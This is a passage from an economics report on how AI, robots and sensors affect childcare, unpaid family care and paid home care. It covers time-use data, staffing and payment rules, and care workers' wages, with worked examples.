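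When a child plays with a machine for an hour while a parent cooks, an adult is nearby and the child's bond with the parent is unaffected, so the objections about attachment and supervision are weak. Deception is still a concern, especially if a game character becomes a daily companion. A toy can also record a secret or bring up an unsuitable topic within minutes. If a robot looks after a child all day, every objection applies, and attachment is the most serious. There is little evidence about the cases in between, such as three hours alone with a robot every afternoon.

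### What stops a robot from replacing a nursery worker

The first obstacle is that no robot on the market can change a nappy or pick up a crying baby. This limits parents even at home, where they don't have to follow staffing rules and can buy whatever machine they like. A robot that could do such work would relieve carers of chores, but Sharkey and Sharkey point out that routines such as bathing and feeding also help a baby bond with her carer.

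The law would be the next obstacle in a nursery. Staffing rules limit the number of babies per adult, so even with a very capable robot, a nursery could not give one adult a fifth baby until the government changed the limit. Japan has already relaxed some staffing rules for nursing homes that use monitors. A similar change would be easiest to try at nap time, since sensors can watch sleeping children, but one adult might struggle if all five babies woke at once or the fire alarm went off.

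Liability could delay the use of robots in nurseries even after they became capable and legal. If a robot dropped a baby, her parents could sue both the nursery and the manufacturer, and an insurer might refuse to cover either until the robots had a long safety record. Some parents would also refuse to use a nursery with fewer staff, though others might accept one to save $2,080 a year, particularly if they had no public help with fees.

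A machine could lower the price of childcare without replacing any workers. Bryson suggests that robots may change how many children one adult can manage "without stress or exhaustion". To test this, researchers could compare rooms with four and five babies per worker, with and without the machine, and record injuries, how long babies cry before someone comes, and how often staff talk to each baby.

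## AI and unpaid care in the home

No staffing rule stops a family from using a machine for part of its care work at home. Families have used machines for housework for over a century, and how they used the time they saved is a useful guide to how AI might affect unpaid care.

### What happened to the time appliances saved

In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that many household inventions saved the labour of everyone except the housewife. An iron stove burned less wood than an open hearth, so men had less to chop, but women still did the cooking. Many families had sent their washing to a laundress, and once they owned a washing machine, the housewife did it herself. When customers had cars, shops stopped delivering and she drove to them. Standards of cleanliness also rose, a point that the sociologist Marianne Cooper (2026) emphasizes in *Can AI Free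 Women from the Mental Load of Caregiving?*

Time diaries of full-time housewives support Cowan's argument. Joann Vanek found in 1974 that they spent just over 50 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and slightly more in the 1960s. But a shrinking share of women were full-time housewives. Valerie Ramey (2009) estimated that between 1900 and 2005 the average working-age American woman's unpaid work at home, including childcare, fell by about 18 hours a week, while men's rose by 13.

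The Pew Research Center's *Modern Parenthood* (2013) reports that American mothers' housework fell from 32 to 18 hours a week between 1965 and 2011, while their paid work rose from 8 to 21 hours and their childcare from 10 to 14. Fathers' childcare rose from 2.5 to 7 hours. *Momfluencers Are Pitching AI as a Better 'Coparent' Than Men* gives a more recent figure of 12.5 hours of childcare for employed mothers, 40 percent more than in 1975.

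Housework fell partly because of appliances, but also because families bought more ready-made food and fathers did more. By 2011, parents had fewer children but spent more time looking after them. If AI saves parents an hour of paperwork, they may likewise spend it on childcare.

### What people ask AI at home

Google has published the most detailed figures on how people use AI outside work. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (2026) covers about 10 million conversations from April 2026 in the Gemini app and AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues used software to sort them into the categories of the American Time Use Survey. Over 86 percent were unrelated to paid work. Leisure accounted for 26 percent of all conversations, education 21 percent and household activities 11 percent.

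The researchers then compared Americans' conversations with how they spend their time, leaving out work and sleep.

| Activity | Share of AI conversations compared with share of time |
|---|---|
| Government services and civic duties | almost 20 times as large |
| Professional and personal services, such as banks and doctors | over 7 times as large |
| Education | 5.8 times as large |
| Shopping | nearly 3 times as large |
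| Household activities | about the same |
| Caring for household members | substantially smaller |
| Eating and drinking | about one-eighteenth |

The figure for government services is high partly because people spend very little time on them on an average day. The low figure for care is unsurprising, since a chatbot cannot do physical tasks such as dressing a toddler, but it probably understates how much carers use AI. A carer's question about a father's benefits could count as government services, and one about a child's homework as education. In tests on invented conversations, the classification software picked the right broad category 73 percent of the time, and it often confused help for someone in the household with help for someone outside it.

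Nearly half of the conversations about medicine, law, money and government took place outside office hours. This could matter to a carer with a job, who may otherwise have to take time off to call an insurer.

These figures show what people ask about, but not whether the answers save them time. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge there is no firm evidence on time saved at home, so they calculate what various time savings would be worth. The average American spends 17.8 hours a week on household work, including childcare. If each hour is valued at $12.02, saving 0.5 percent of that time, about five minutes a week, would be worth $14.9 billion a year nationally, and saving 5 percent would be worth $149 billion.

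### Does saved time become free time?

In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) tried to measure how generative AI affects people's time. They used browsing records from home computers in more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. A language model labelled 160,000 websites as productive, leisure or mixed. Productive sites included search, shopping, education and job-hunting sites.

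ChatGPT users may differ from other people in ways that also affect their browsing, such as having just lost a job. The researchers therefore used each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to predict whether it would adopt the chatbot. Households that had spent more time on sites ChatGPT could partly replace, such as study and reference sites, were more likely to adopt it.

By these estimates, adopting ChatGPT greatly increased the time households spent on leisure sites, especially games, but not on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, where it stayed the same. When people spend more time online for other reasons, such as bad weather, they normally do more productive browsing too. Blank and colleagues infer that ChatGPT made productive tasks 76 to 176 percent more efficient, so adopters needed less time for them. At those rates, an hour-long task would take 22 to 34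 minutes.

The estimated effect is hard to believe because it implies that adopters spent about 4.5 times as long on leisure sites as they otherwise would have. Households whose earlier browsing made them noticeably more likely to benefit were only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT, and their leisure browsing grew by about 4 percent more. As in the study of robot subsidies in Japan, the method attributes this small difference to the few extra adopters.

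Time on productive sites also didn't fall, so the extra leisure browsing must have replaced something else, such as television, sleep or time on a phone. The data cover only home computers, so they cannot show which. They also provide little evidence about care. Around the time they used ChatGPT, people disproportionately visited Google and online learning platforms, which suggests that much of the use was for schoolwork.

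### Planning and remembering

Care at home also involves anticipating what someone will need, arranging it and remembering to check that it happened. New America's *U.S. Women and the Mental Load* describes the "mental load" as this thinking combined with the emotional work of caring. Time diaries largely miss it, because a parent can worry about a vaccination appointment while cooking.

The Straits Times' *Can AI apps be a mum's second brain?* (2026) describes a five-year-old in Kansas City who could not borrow a library book because he had not returned the last one. His family had not realized that the school's return day changed from week to week. An app that reads school emails could have reminded them.

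Slaughter and Patel Thompson (2024) argue that such assistants could give families more time together, but only if the assistants do the hidden part of the work. Software can easily copy a child's football fixtures into a calendar. A parent also has to find the pitch, check which colour shirt to bring, sign up to provide snacks and ask the other parent to go if there is a clash. Parents keep much of the information for these tasks in their heads. Patel Thompson founded Milo, a company that makes a family assistant, and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

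AI agents can now do most of the tasks involved in a child's football if parents give them access to their email and calendars. But in *Labor and love*, Daminger doubts that assistants will greatly reduce the total amount of planning, because people who hand over one mental task usually take on another. She could tell an assistant never to book a meeting before 11, but she makes exceptions for colleagues abroad, so she would have to keep updating its instructions. She expects AI to be an excellent helper but not a manager, because a manager decides what is worth doing, and that depends on knowing and caring about the family. Software that can learn exceptions from past choices weakens her objection about updating instructions. It does less to answer her objection about management, because a parent may want to decide for herself whether her son should give up football.

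Somebody also has to check the assistant's work. Suppose it handles 40 messages a week from schools and doctors and gets 98 percent of them right. It will make a mistake about every nine days. If the mother cannot tell which message it got wrong, she must either check them all or accept the mistakes. She might accept a late library book, but not a missed change to her father's heart medicine. An assistant therefore saves the most effort on tasks where mistakes do little harm.

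Users are enthusiastic. The Straits Times reports a survey in which two in three parents felt that AI had reduced their mental load. A mother interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) estimated that an app saved her up to five hours of meal planning a week. That is unlikely to be typical, since it would be more than a quarter of the time the average American spends on all household work. Feeling less burdened is a benefit even if no time is saved, but users' reports probably leave out people who found an app useless and stopped using it.

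### Who manages the assistant

Women do most of this planning. The New Yorker's *The A.I. Gender Gap Meets the Parenting Gender Gap* (2026) cites a survey of more than 2,000 American parents that introduced the term "gendered cognitive stickiness" for the way couples assign the thinking to the woman by default. *The invisible chore that may matter more for women’s relationship happiness* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which both sexes agreed that women carry more of the load. Women were happier with their relationships when couples shared it equally, while men were happier when their partners did more. If that is typical, men have little reason to offer to take on more of the planning.

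Cooper argues that AI may leave this division of labour unchanged. Earlier technology gave women new tasks, such as handling the family's online messages and supervising children's screen time, and phones made them feel permanently on duty. AI is also arriving when mothers face very high expectations. An assistant that can find six summer camps in a minute may lead a mother to compare all six, when she would once have settled for the first. Companies may reinforce the pattern by selling assistants mainly to overwhelmed mothers, as Axios' *AI is triaging mothers' hidden labor* (2025) reports.

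Suppose a woman does four hours of planning a week and her husband does one. An assistant that halves both leaves her with two hours and him with half an hour. She saves an hour and a half more than he does, but she still does 80 percent of the planning. If she also spends half an hour a week checking the assistant's work, her share rises to 83 percent. Cooper can therefore be right about the division of labour even if AI saves women more time than men.

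Brookings' *The gendered division of household labor and emerging technologies* suggests that AI might also narrow the gap between men's and women's household work by reducing the mental load. Co-author Beth Humberd gave UMass Lowell the example of a father who asks ChatGPT for things to do with the children instead of calling their mother at work, which saves her an interruption. But this helps only if the father notices that the children need something to do.

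### Sensors and apps for family carers

Families have used simpler digital tools for years. *The risks and opportunities of adopting digital technologies* (Hertog, Shi and Rodel, 2025) reviewed 83 publications on the subject, mostly from rich countries and urban China. It found that families commonly use digital tools only for watching over someone, coordinating with other carers and finding information, and not for washing, dressing or feeding.

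Monitoring can help both caregivers and the people they care for. In one study, people with dementia said they would like their families to be able to track their location. Adult children who live far away can check on a parent and respond if a sensor detects a fall. Baby monitors led some parents to move infants into a separate room earlier than planned, which improved the parents' sleep but reduced physical closeness.

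The tools also create work. A relative has to install them, fix them and teach others to use them, and false alarms can wear carers out. A device that saves a daughter a visit may still interrupt her with alerts all afternoon at the office, so that she is caring while at work. Men seem to do more of the technical maintenance, but interviews with 147 Chinese parents found that mothers still did most of the online searching and messaging with teachers.

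Hertog and colleagues also warn about privacy. A home monitor records an older person's habits, but she may be unable to see the data or understand what she has agreed to. Many systems work only indoors, which can encourage families to keep her at home. Parents sometimes have no choice about sharing data, because a nursery or school requires them to use its app.

### One carer's week

The total saving depends on how much of the week a carer spends on tasks that software can do. For example, a woman might spend 30 hours a week looking after her mother, who has moderate dementia and lives with her. The hours and savings below are invented, on the assumption that she uses good software and sensors that families can already buy.

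| Task | Hours | Hours saved | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct care: washing, dressing and toileting | 8 | 0 | |
| Direct care: meals and company | 5 | 0 | |
| Direct care: watching over her mother | 5 | 1 | Sensors allow short errands |
| Housework: cooking, cleaning and laundry | 6 | 0.25 | Menu planning |
| Housework: shopping | 2 | 0.75 | Lists and online orders |
| Driving to appointments | 1 | 0 | |
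| Administration: forms, bills, bookings and messages | 3 | 1.5 | Drafting, form-filling and reminders |
| Checking and fixing the tools | 0 | −0.5 | |
| Total | 30 | 3 | |

She saves three hours, or 10 percent, which is less than half of the 24 percent that the experts in Lehdonvirta and colleagues' study had forecast for adult care by about now. She would save five hours if the assistant did all the administration and needed no checking. To save much more, she would need a machine that could clean the kitchen or help her mother in the bathroom.

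Her brother lives 300 miles away and spends six hours a week helping, four of them on their mother's finances and insurance. If AI halves those four hours, it saves him a third of the time he spends helping. AI therefore saves a larger share of time for the relative who does the least hands-on care. He could use the two hours to take over his sister's remaining administration, but he may not offer.

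The value of the three hours to her depends on when she gets them. If they come in one block on a Saturday, she can see a friend or sleep. Getting them ten minutes at a time would make her week less hectic but would not let her take on a paid shift.

### Why GDP would hardly change

At the $20.41 an hour that AARP uses to value family care, three hours of care a week are worth about $3,200 a year. None of this counts towards GDP, because unpaid care falls outside the production boundary. If a caregiver pays $20 a month for an AI assistant that saves her those hours, GDP includes the $240 a year she spends on it, but if she uses a free one and rests during the time she saves, GDP doesn't change.

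GDP can fall when AI helps a family. Coyle, who advised Google on its study, gives the example of a British lawyer who might charge £12,000 to obtain probate and settle a dead parent's estate. Chatbots can increasingly do much of the paperwork for free, and GDP falls unless the family spends the money it saves on something else.

More work could move into the home in this way than in the past. In a guest comment in the Google report, Coyle notes that the share of American nonfarm jobs in services households could provide for themselves, including childcare, home healthcare and meals, grew from about 11 percent in 1990 to 15.7 percent in 2025. AI could help families do some of this work faster or better.

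Coyle cites an estimate that Americans spend six working days a year dealing with government bureaucracy, and thinks AI could reduce this. But she says governments have mostly looked to AI to cut their own costs, not to save citizens time. Suppose a benefits office replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot, and a daughter then needs an extra hour to correct a mistake in her mother's payments. The office's budget would show the money saved, but no public account would include the daughter's extra hour.

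## Software in paid home care and who gains the time it saves

When an AI assistant saves a family an hour, the family decides how to use it. In paid home care, the aide, her client, her agency and whoever pays the agency may all want the hour.

### Software in a single visit

When an aide visits an 84-year-old man for two hours to help him wash, dress and eat, software can play a part before, during and after the visit. *A New Era of Care*, which the National Council on Aging's workforce centre published in April 2026, covers 40 responsibilities in home care, half of them aides' and half agencies'. It includes tools that agencies already use, consumer gadgets and tools that could be adapted for home care.

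| Part of the visit | What software does | Current use |
|---|---|---|
| Matching aide and client | Compares skills, languages, preferences and free hours | Agencies use it |
| Planning the day | Fits visits around travel and cancellations | Agencies use it |
| Checking in and out | Records who visited, where and when | Compulsory for Medicaid visits |
| Watching for falls | Detects a fall with a camera, watch or floor sensor | On sale |
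| Noticing distress | Listens for agitation and sends the aide advice | On sale |
| Writing notes | Turns speech into a record | Common in clinics, mostly a proposal for aides |
| Billing | Checks records against insurers' rules and flags refused claims | Healthcare companies use it |

The council's main example of software for notes is Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, which is for doctors and nurses in clinics. Some agencies have started giving similar tools to visiting nurses. An aide's notes are usually shorter than a nurse's, and may be little more than a checklist and a sentence about how much the client ate.

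The National Council on Aging found very few rigorous, independent evaluations of these tools. Honor, a large home care network, says its matching system helps it keep more aides and satisfy more clients, but nobody has independently verified this.

### How much time better notes save

The best evidence on software for writing notes in long-term care comes from nursing homes. In *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation*, Schwabe, Ferizaj and colleagues (2026) timed 52 nurses in 14 German homes before they got a dictation app, and 44 of them again about eight weeks later. Documentation time fell from 54 to 39 minutes per morning shift, an adjusted saving of 28 percent. The study had no control group, and the observers worked for the company that makes the app. Nurses also rated their records as slightly less complete afterwards, though that change could be due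 to chance.

The Finnish Institute of Occupational Health's *Artificial intelligence eased the memory load of nurses* reports a larger saving, with data entry falling from about 45 minutes per worker per day to 21. These figures come from the software's records, so they may miss work that staff did outside the system.

In a private home, an aide who dictates "he seemed more confused today" may have to say it in front of the client. The internet connection may be poor, and the television may be on. The closest study to this setting, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, was a small pilot among doctors who visit dying patients at home, and its results on time saved were mixed.

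If an aide's paperwork fell by 28 percent, as the German nurses' did, she would need to start with 107 minutes of it a day to save half an hour. Few aides have that much paperwork, so most of a half-hour saving would have to come from better routes and fewer scheduling mistakes.

People also overestimate how much time these tools save. The German nurses' estimates of their documentation time fell by 31 minutes, twice the reduction that observers measured. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 252 physicians in which 86.5 percent thought an AI scribe had cut their documentation time, but their impressions were unrelated to the measured change. If an agency cut paid time by the 31 minutes its staff reported saving, it could leave them with 16 minutes of unpaid work a day.

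### Falls, hospital stays and turnover

The most striking health result in the council's report comes from a two-year study of 490 residents in six assisted living communities. Residents who used CarePredict, a wearable that tracks daily activity, had 69 percent fewer falls and 40 percent fewer hospital stays. With only six communities, differences in staffing or residents' health could explain much of this. Assisted living also has staff in the building who can respond when the system detects that someone is walking more slowly, while an alert about someone who lives alone may go to a daughter an hour away.

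Makers' accuracy figures can also be misleading. Kami Vision claims that its fall-detection camera is 99.5 percent accurate. If a camera with that accuracy checked for a fall once an hour during a client's 16 waking hours each day, it would make about 29 mistakes a year. A client who fell twice a year would get far more false alarms than real ones.

The evidence on staff turnover is no better. IBM claims that its software predicts with 95 percent accuracy which employees will leave, and that it has improved retention by 25 percent. These figures are the company's own and don't come from home care. The council suggests that combining agencies' data could reduce missed visits, but reports no measured effect.

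### How the payment rule affects saved time

Suppose an aide makes four two-hour visits a day at $17.21 an hour, and her agency receives $30 an hour for them. New software lets her finish the work on each visit seven and a half minutes sooner, which saves half an hour a day. The agency can let her spend that time with clients, stop paying her for it, or save it up for extra visits. The payment rule affects which option the agency prefers.

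The table shows how much the agency would gain or lose per day, before paying for the software. The amounts per visit and per client are set so that the agency starts with the same income under all three rules.

| How the agency is paid | Clients get the time | Aide loses paid time | Agency adds visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 an hour | no change | loses $6.40 | no change |
| $60 a visit | no change | gains $8.60 | gains $15 |
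| A fixed monthly sum per client | no change | gains $8.60 | gains $15 if new clients join |

If the agency is paid by the hour, both it and the aide want visits to stay at two hours. The risk is that the payer will authorize shorter visits, which could save it $15 a day. If the agency is paid per visit, it gains most by fitting in more visits. If it is paid a fixed sum per client, it gains by taking on new clients or spending less time with current ones.

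In the United States, Medicaid usually pays for personal care in 15-minute units, while Medicare generally pays home health agencies a fixed amount for each 30-day period. An agency does not directly earn more by giving its clients the time that software saves. This can change if the payment also covers hospital bills, as it does in PACE, a program that receives a monthly sum for all of a frail person's care. A longer visit could then pay for itself by preventing a hospital stay.

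Who gains the saved time also depends on how the agency pays the aide. If she earned a flat $34.42 a visit, she could go home half an hour early with the same $137.68, which works out to $18.36 an hour. She would keep that gain only until the agency lowered the rate per visit.

Clinics provide some evidence of what employers and staff do with saved time. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom got an AI scribe. Clinicians with a scribe spent 13 fewer minutes on electronic records for every eight hours of scheduled patient time than those without one. They also saw about one more patient every two weeks, which brought in an estimated $167 a month per clinician. The time they spent on records outside scheduled hours did not clearly fall.

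A clinician with 20 patient hours a week would save about 33 minutes. If a visit takes half an hour, seeing the extra patients would take nearly half of that time. At four of the five health systems, clinicians chose whether to get a scribe, so those who did may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. An aide would find it harder to fit in another client than a clinician would, because she has to travel to each one and stay longer.

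### Electronic visit tracking

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, U.S. states must electronically track Medicaid-funded personal care and home health visits or lose some federal money. The requirement took effect in 2020 for personal care and in 2023 for home health care. Each record must include the service, client, aide, date, place, and start and end times. Many aides check in with an app that uses their phone's location, though some states also accept a call from the client's landline.

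Tracking helps payers catch agencies that bill for visits that never happened. It can also alert an agency when an aide has not arrived, so the agency can send someone else if anyone is free. Disabled clients have objected that a record of the aide's location can reveal where the clients go.

When visit times are recorded exactly, an agency can lose money if an aide finishes early. Suppose Medicaid pays $7.50 for each complete 15-minute unit and nothing for a partial one. An aide who leaves a two-hour visit seven and a half minutes early has completed seven units instead of eight, so the agency loses $7.50, or $30 over four such visits. The agency would probably tell her to stay until the end, and the client would get the extra time. States round differently, and a payer that counted every minute would give the agency less reason to keep her there.

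### Employers' hopes and aides' fears

Employers' strongest argument is that they cannot find enough staff. In American services for older and disabled people, turnover was 45 percent in 2024, according to *New Report Highlights Persistent Challenges and Signs of Progress*, and 70 percent of those who left had been in the job less than a year. Eighteen percent of agencies had turned away or stopped accepting new clients because they were short of staff, down from 29 percent in 2023. If software saved each of 100 aides half an hour a day, their agency could in principle provide 25 more two-hour visits a day without hiring anyone.

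Nicole Howell of the National Council on Aging says in its *New Research Outlines the Promises and Risks of AI Use* that good AI tools can give aides "more time to focus on people rather than paperwork". AARP adds the condition that the tools must not redistribute or intensify existing work.

In *We Are the Dirty Hands*, Green, Ruth and colleagues (2026) asked care workers what they expected from sensors in clients' homes. In 2024 they held one workshop with 18 home aides, all Pacific Islanders, and another with six nursing assistants. Each workshop ran for about three hours a day over two days. Participants watched a video about a fictional system that predicts a client, Mr. Jones, may fall. A voice assistant tells him to sit down, and his aide, Maria, gets an alert while she is doing the laundry. She then has to persuade him to do a balance exercise. Participants listed the system's possible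 benefits and harms, then redesigned it to keep the benefits.

Many of the aides feared losing work. One said the system might make the job less stressful but could also "cut down our hours". Another asked whether it would take her job and then suggested disabling the system. The nursing assistants worried less, because their patients need so much hands-on help.

Aides also feared that agencies would raise their fees to pay for the system, and that clients would respond by hiring someone cheaper off the books. One had already lost a job when a friend offered to look after her clients for less. Others expected extra work learning the system and explaining it to reluctant clients. One recalled getting the blame when a high-tech toilet she didn't know how to operate burned a client.

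The aides had mixed views on cameras. Several wanted proof when clients hit them or made racist remarks, because families did not always believe them, but they feared that families would misread the footage. One aide designed a button for logging her activities, which could also document her hours when she asked for a raise. Another proposed installing switched-off cameras, so that clients would behave better without anyone recording the aide.

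The workshops were small, and the facilitators encouraged participants to consider harms to themselves and to criticize the system. The study therefore helps explain why aides might resist sensors, but it cannot show how many hours a real system would remove.

Green and colleagues distinguish between reducing an aide's burden and reducing her paid work. The council presents automatic monitoring as a relief from constant vigilance, but vigilance is most of the job for aides who are paid to sit with a client overnight. If a sensor replaced an eight-hour overnight shift, the aide would lose about $138 in pay.

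Home care agencies can be short of staff even when their aides want more hours, because clients mostly want help in the morning and at bedtime. An agency may have too few aides at those times and too little work for them in the afternoon. Software that saves time in the afternoon does little to ease the shortage, but it could still reduce an aide's pay.

### Care platforms

Online platforms save families time by letting them search for a carer directly, often without an agency. *Visible but Precarious* (Social Policy Blog, 2026), by Mert Koçak and Elifcan Çelebi, describes their analysis of more than 15,000 care workers' profiles on four platforms in Türkiye. They argue that the platforms "formalise visibility rather than employment". Families can easily find a worker and sometimes see that the platform has checked her identity, but the platform does not check whether she has the right to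 work.

About 4 percent of the 5.1 million foreign nationals in Türkiye have a work permit, and over 90 percent of migrants' profiles do not mention legal status. A worker without a permit may be afraid to complain if an employer withholds wages. Workers also have to spend time making themselves attractive to employers. Migrant women mention cooking more than twice as often as Turkish women, and some migrants mention a Turkish spouse.

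Profiles show how workers present themselves, but not who gets hired or what they earn. For *Hidden platform subsidies*, Ettarfi and Schwiter (2025) interviewed 24 platform care workers and found that support from the workers' social networks hid how little they earned.

### Rules that give workers a say

The Cures Act requires states to consider input from aides, clients and family caregivers when they set up visit tracking, and to offer aides training. In Germany, employers generally need the agreement of the works council, which represents staff, before they introduce technology that can monitor staff. Staff representatives at each participating nursing home had to approve Schwabe and colleagues' study before managers could invite nurses to take part.

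A European Union directive on platform work requires platforms to tell workers about automated monitoring and to have a person review important decisions, such as closing an account. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. But rights to information and consultation help workers more when they have a union, and Murphy (2026) notes in *Care Platforms* that worker organization in home care is generally weak. In 2024, the ILO's members took a first step towards a binding convention on platform work, and IDWF questioned whether the convention would fully cover domestic and care workers.

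These rules give workers some influence over the technology, but no claim to the time it saves. An agency could give them that claim by guaranteeing their hours. In the example of the four visits, if the agency guaranteed the aide eight paid hours a day, it could not save $8.60 by sending her home early. It could still use the saved half hour for training, a longer visit or another client.

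## Whether care workers will be paid more

A guarantee of paid hours protects an aide's weekly income but not her hourly wage. In Baumol's model, that wage should rise along with wages elsewhere, though it can remain lower. The median American aide earns 70 percent of the median for all occupations. AI could widen or narrow that gap, depending partly on why care pays so little now.

### The size of the care penalty

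Aides have less schooling than the average worker, which explains some of the gap. The rest could be a care penalty, but carers may also differ from other people in ways that no survey records. To account for such differences, *Wages of Virtue* (England, Budig and Folbre, 2001) used annual interviews with 10,670 young Americans between 1982 and 1993 to measure how each person's hourly pay changed when they moved into or out of care work. It defined care work as any face-to-face service that develops the recipient's health or abilities, which includes teaching and medicine. It also adjusted for changes in education, experience, union coverage and the skill the job required.

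Men earned about 5 percent less in care work than in their other jobs, and women earned 10 percent less. The paper puts the penalty for women in childcare at 41 percent, but it seems to treat log points as percentages. If so, the true figure is about 34 percent. Nurses earned more than expected.

Budig, Hodges and England, in *Wages of Nurturant and Reproductive Care Workers*, followed the same generation until 2012, when the oldest were in their fifties. The paper separates "nurturant" work, which is roughly direct care plus teaching and medicine, from "reproductive" work such as cleaning, cooking and laundry. The table compares pay in each with pay outside care.

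| Adjusted for | Nurturant, women | Nurturant, men | Reproductive, women | Reproductive, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location only | +4% | +6% | −30% | −29% |
| Fixed personal traits | −9% | −5% | −7% | −11% |
| Also education, experience and skill required | −16% | −15% | −2% | −8% |
| Also share of women in the job | −14% | −11% | −1% | −6% |

Cleaners and cooks earn little mainly because they have less education and experience, which would lower their pay in most jobs. Nurturant workers have qualifications that should earn them more than other people, so their pay penalty is larger when they are compared with people who have similar qualifications. Aides do both kinds of work, so these averages do not show how large their penalty is.

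The estimate also depends on which jobs researchers compare with care. *Gender Inequality, Bargaining, and Pay in Care Services in the United States* (Folbre, Gautham and Smith, 2023) found that full-time workers in health, education and social services earned 19 percent less than similar workers in business services. The gap was only 3 percent when the researchers followed individuals who switched between the two within a year. The 3 percent figure is probably too low, because only about 2,250 people switched and mistakes in recording their industry would shrink the estimate.

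### Why care pays less

Sexism is the most familiar explanation. England and Folbre argue in *The Cost of Caring* (1999) that people undervalue caring because they associate it with women. If employers paid less for any job that women usually do, adjusting for the share of women in each job would remove the penalty. In Budig and colleagues' study, this adjustment removed about an eighth of the nurturant penalty for women and a quarter for men. But the prejudice may be more specific to care. England and colleagues suggest that people see patience and empathy as natural in mothers and therefore don't count them as skills. Adjusting for the share of women would not detect that prejudice.

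Carers also benefit people who never pay them. Folbre and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing one of the worst 5 percent of teachers with an average one raises students' lifetime earnings by more than $250,000, far more than a teacher earns in a year. This is a good reason to expect society to buy too little care, but it doesn't fully explain low pay. Buyers who ignore part of the benefit will hire fewer carers, but they still have to match what the carers they hire could earn elsewhere, unless those carers can't or don't want to leave.

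Some carers accept lower pay because they find the work rewarding. Studies that follow the same people over time cannot rule this out, since a woman who loves looking after children may accept less for doing that than for office work. Employers may even prefer applicants who will work for little. Folbre and colleagues point out that the quality of care is hard to observe, so an employer may take willingness to accept low pay as a sign of good motives.

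Love of the work may explain why some care workers stay, but it doesn't attract enough people to fill the jobs. An employer has to pay enough to attract the last worker it needs, who may not be especially devoted. Many American care workers quit within their first year. KCJJ, an Iowa radio station, reports a survey in which care workers said they left mainly because they could not live on the pay.

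Employers can also hold wages down when workers have few other employers to choose from. Folbre and colleagues cite evidence of this for American hospitals and public schools. It is less clear that employers have this power over aides, who can usually find work in a shop or warehouse. The childcare centres in Brown and Herbst's study did not cut staff when the minimum wage rose, which suggests that they could already have paid more, but they covered part of the increase by raising prices.

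Collective bargaining seems to raise pay somewhat. PHI's *The Union Effect for Direct Care Workers* (2025) finds that unionized workers earn $1.39 an hour, or 9 percent, more than non-union workers, though unions may be more common where pay is already higher.

Limits on who can do the job appear to affect pay more. Budig and colleagues found that care jobs requiring both a degree and a strict licence, such as medicine and nursing, paid women 8 percent more and men 19 percent more than similar work outside care. Among less educated medical workers and childcare workers, women earned 15 percent less and men 6 percent less. Teachers and professors, who need degrees but face looser licensing, had the largest penalties, at 19 percent for women and 23 percent for men.

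Licensing may not fully explain doctors' and nurses' pay, because health insurance also pays for much of their work. England and colleagues suggest that Medicare and Medicaid helped raise nurses' pay by increasing demand for them. Public funding therefore doesn't always lead to low wages; it depends on whether the price the government pays can rise.

### What a fixed price does

Suppose Medicaid pays an agency $30 for an hour of care. The aide gets $17.21 and the remaining $12.79 covers the agency's other costs. The agency employs 100 aides, exactly as many as its clients need. Then AI makes other businesses more productive, and the shops and warehouses that compete for the same workers raise wages by 10 percent.

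Assume that for each 1 percent fall in aides' pay relative to pay in those other jobs, about 2 percent fewer people are willing to work as aides. Assume also that if clients paid for their own care, they would buy 0.5 percent less of it for each 1 percent rise in price.

| | Price per hour | Aide's wage | Aides employed | Vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $30.00 | $17.21 | 100 | 0 |
| Medicaid keeps its price | $30.00 | $17.21 | 83 | 17 |
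| Clients pay and the price can rise | $31.49 | $18.70 | 98 | 0 |
| Medicaid raises its price to match | $31.72 | $18.93 | 100 | 0 |

When Medicaid fixes the price of care, the cost disease produces vacancies instead of higher wages. The agency would like to hire 17 more aides but can't afford the wage that would attract them. Some clients therefore get no care, although the official price of care doesn't rise. A 5.7 percent increase in Medicaid's price would let the agency pay that wage and fill the jobs.

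English social care also combines staff shortages with low pay. The Resolution Foundation (2025), a British think tank, reports that the sector's vacancy rate was 7 percent, compared with 2.5 percent across the economy, and that frontline carers earned an average of £12.23 an hour, only 79p above the minimum wage. Almost a quarter of the workforce left their role in 2024–25.

Many care workers could earn more in the National Health Service. Support workers earn £7,048 a year less than comparable NHS staff, according to The Care Workers' Charity's summary of *Unfair to Care*, a report by the care provider Community Integrated Care. The summary gives the gap as 28.6 percent less, but together the two figures imply full-time pay well below the legal minimum. The 28.6 percent is probably how much more the NHS staff earn, which would make carers' pay about 22 percent lower. Taxes fund both the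 NHS and much of social care, so carers' low pay partly reflects how governments divide their money.

A bigger budget does not necessarily raise pay. Gonalons-Pons and colleagues studied Medicaid spending on home care in 36 American states between 2008 and 2019, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute. Average spending per state doubled to $1.5 billion, but wages stayed at $11 to $12 an hour. Each extra $1 million should have paid for five to seven more workers, but the workforce grew by only about one. The researchers could not establish where the rest of the money went, though they suggest it went to administration or more care from the same workers. Spending can double because a state covers more people, even if the state still pays too little per hour of care to attract staff.

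### More buyers and more applicants

AI can affect care wages through demand and supply. If it makes people richer, they can buy more care. If it eliminates other jobs, more people will apply to be aides.

Suppose that, at the current wage of $17.21 an hour, demand for aides grows by 10 percent and the number of people willing to do the job grows by 20 percent. Suppose also that a 1 percent fall in the wage leads clients to buy 0.5 percent more care (an elasticity of demand of 0.5) and 1 percent of aides to leave (an elasticity of supply of 1). The new wage is the current one multiplied by (1.10/1.20)^(1/1.5), or $16.24, a fall of 5.6 percent. The number of aides in work rises by 13 percent.

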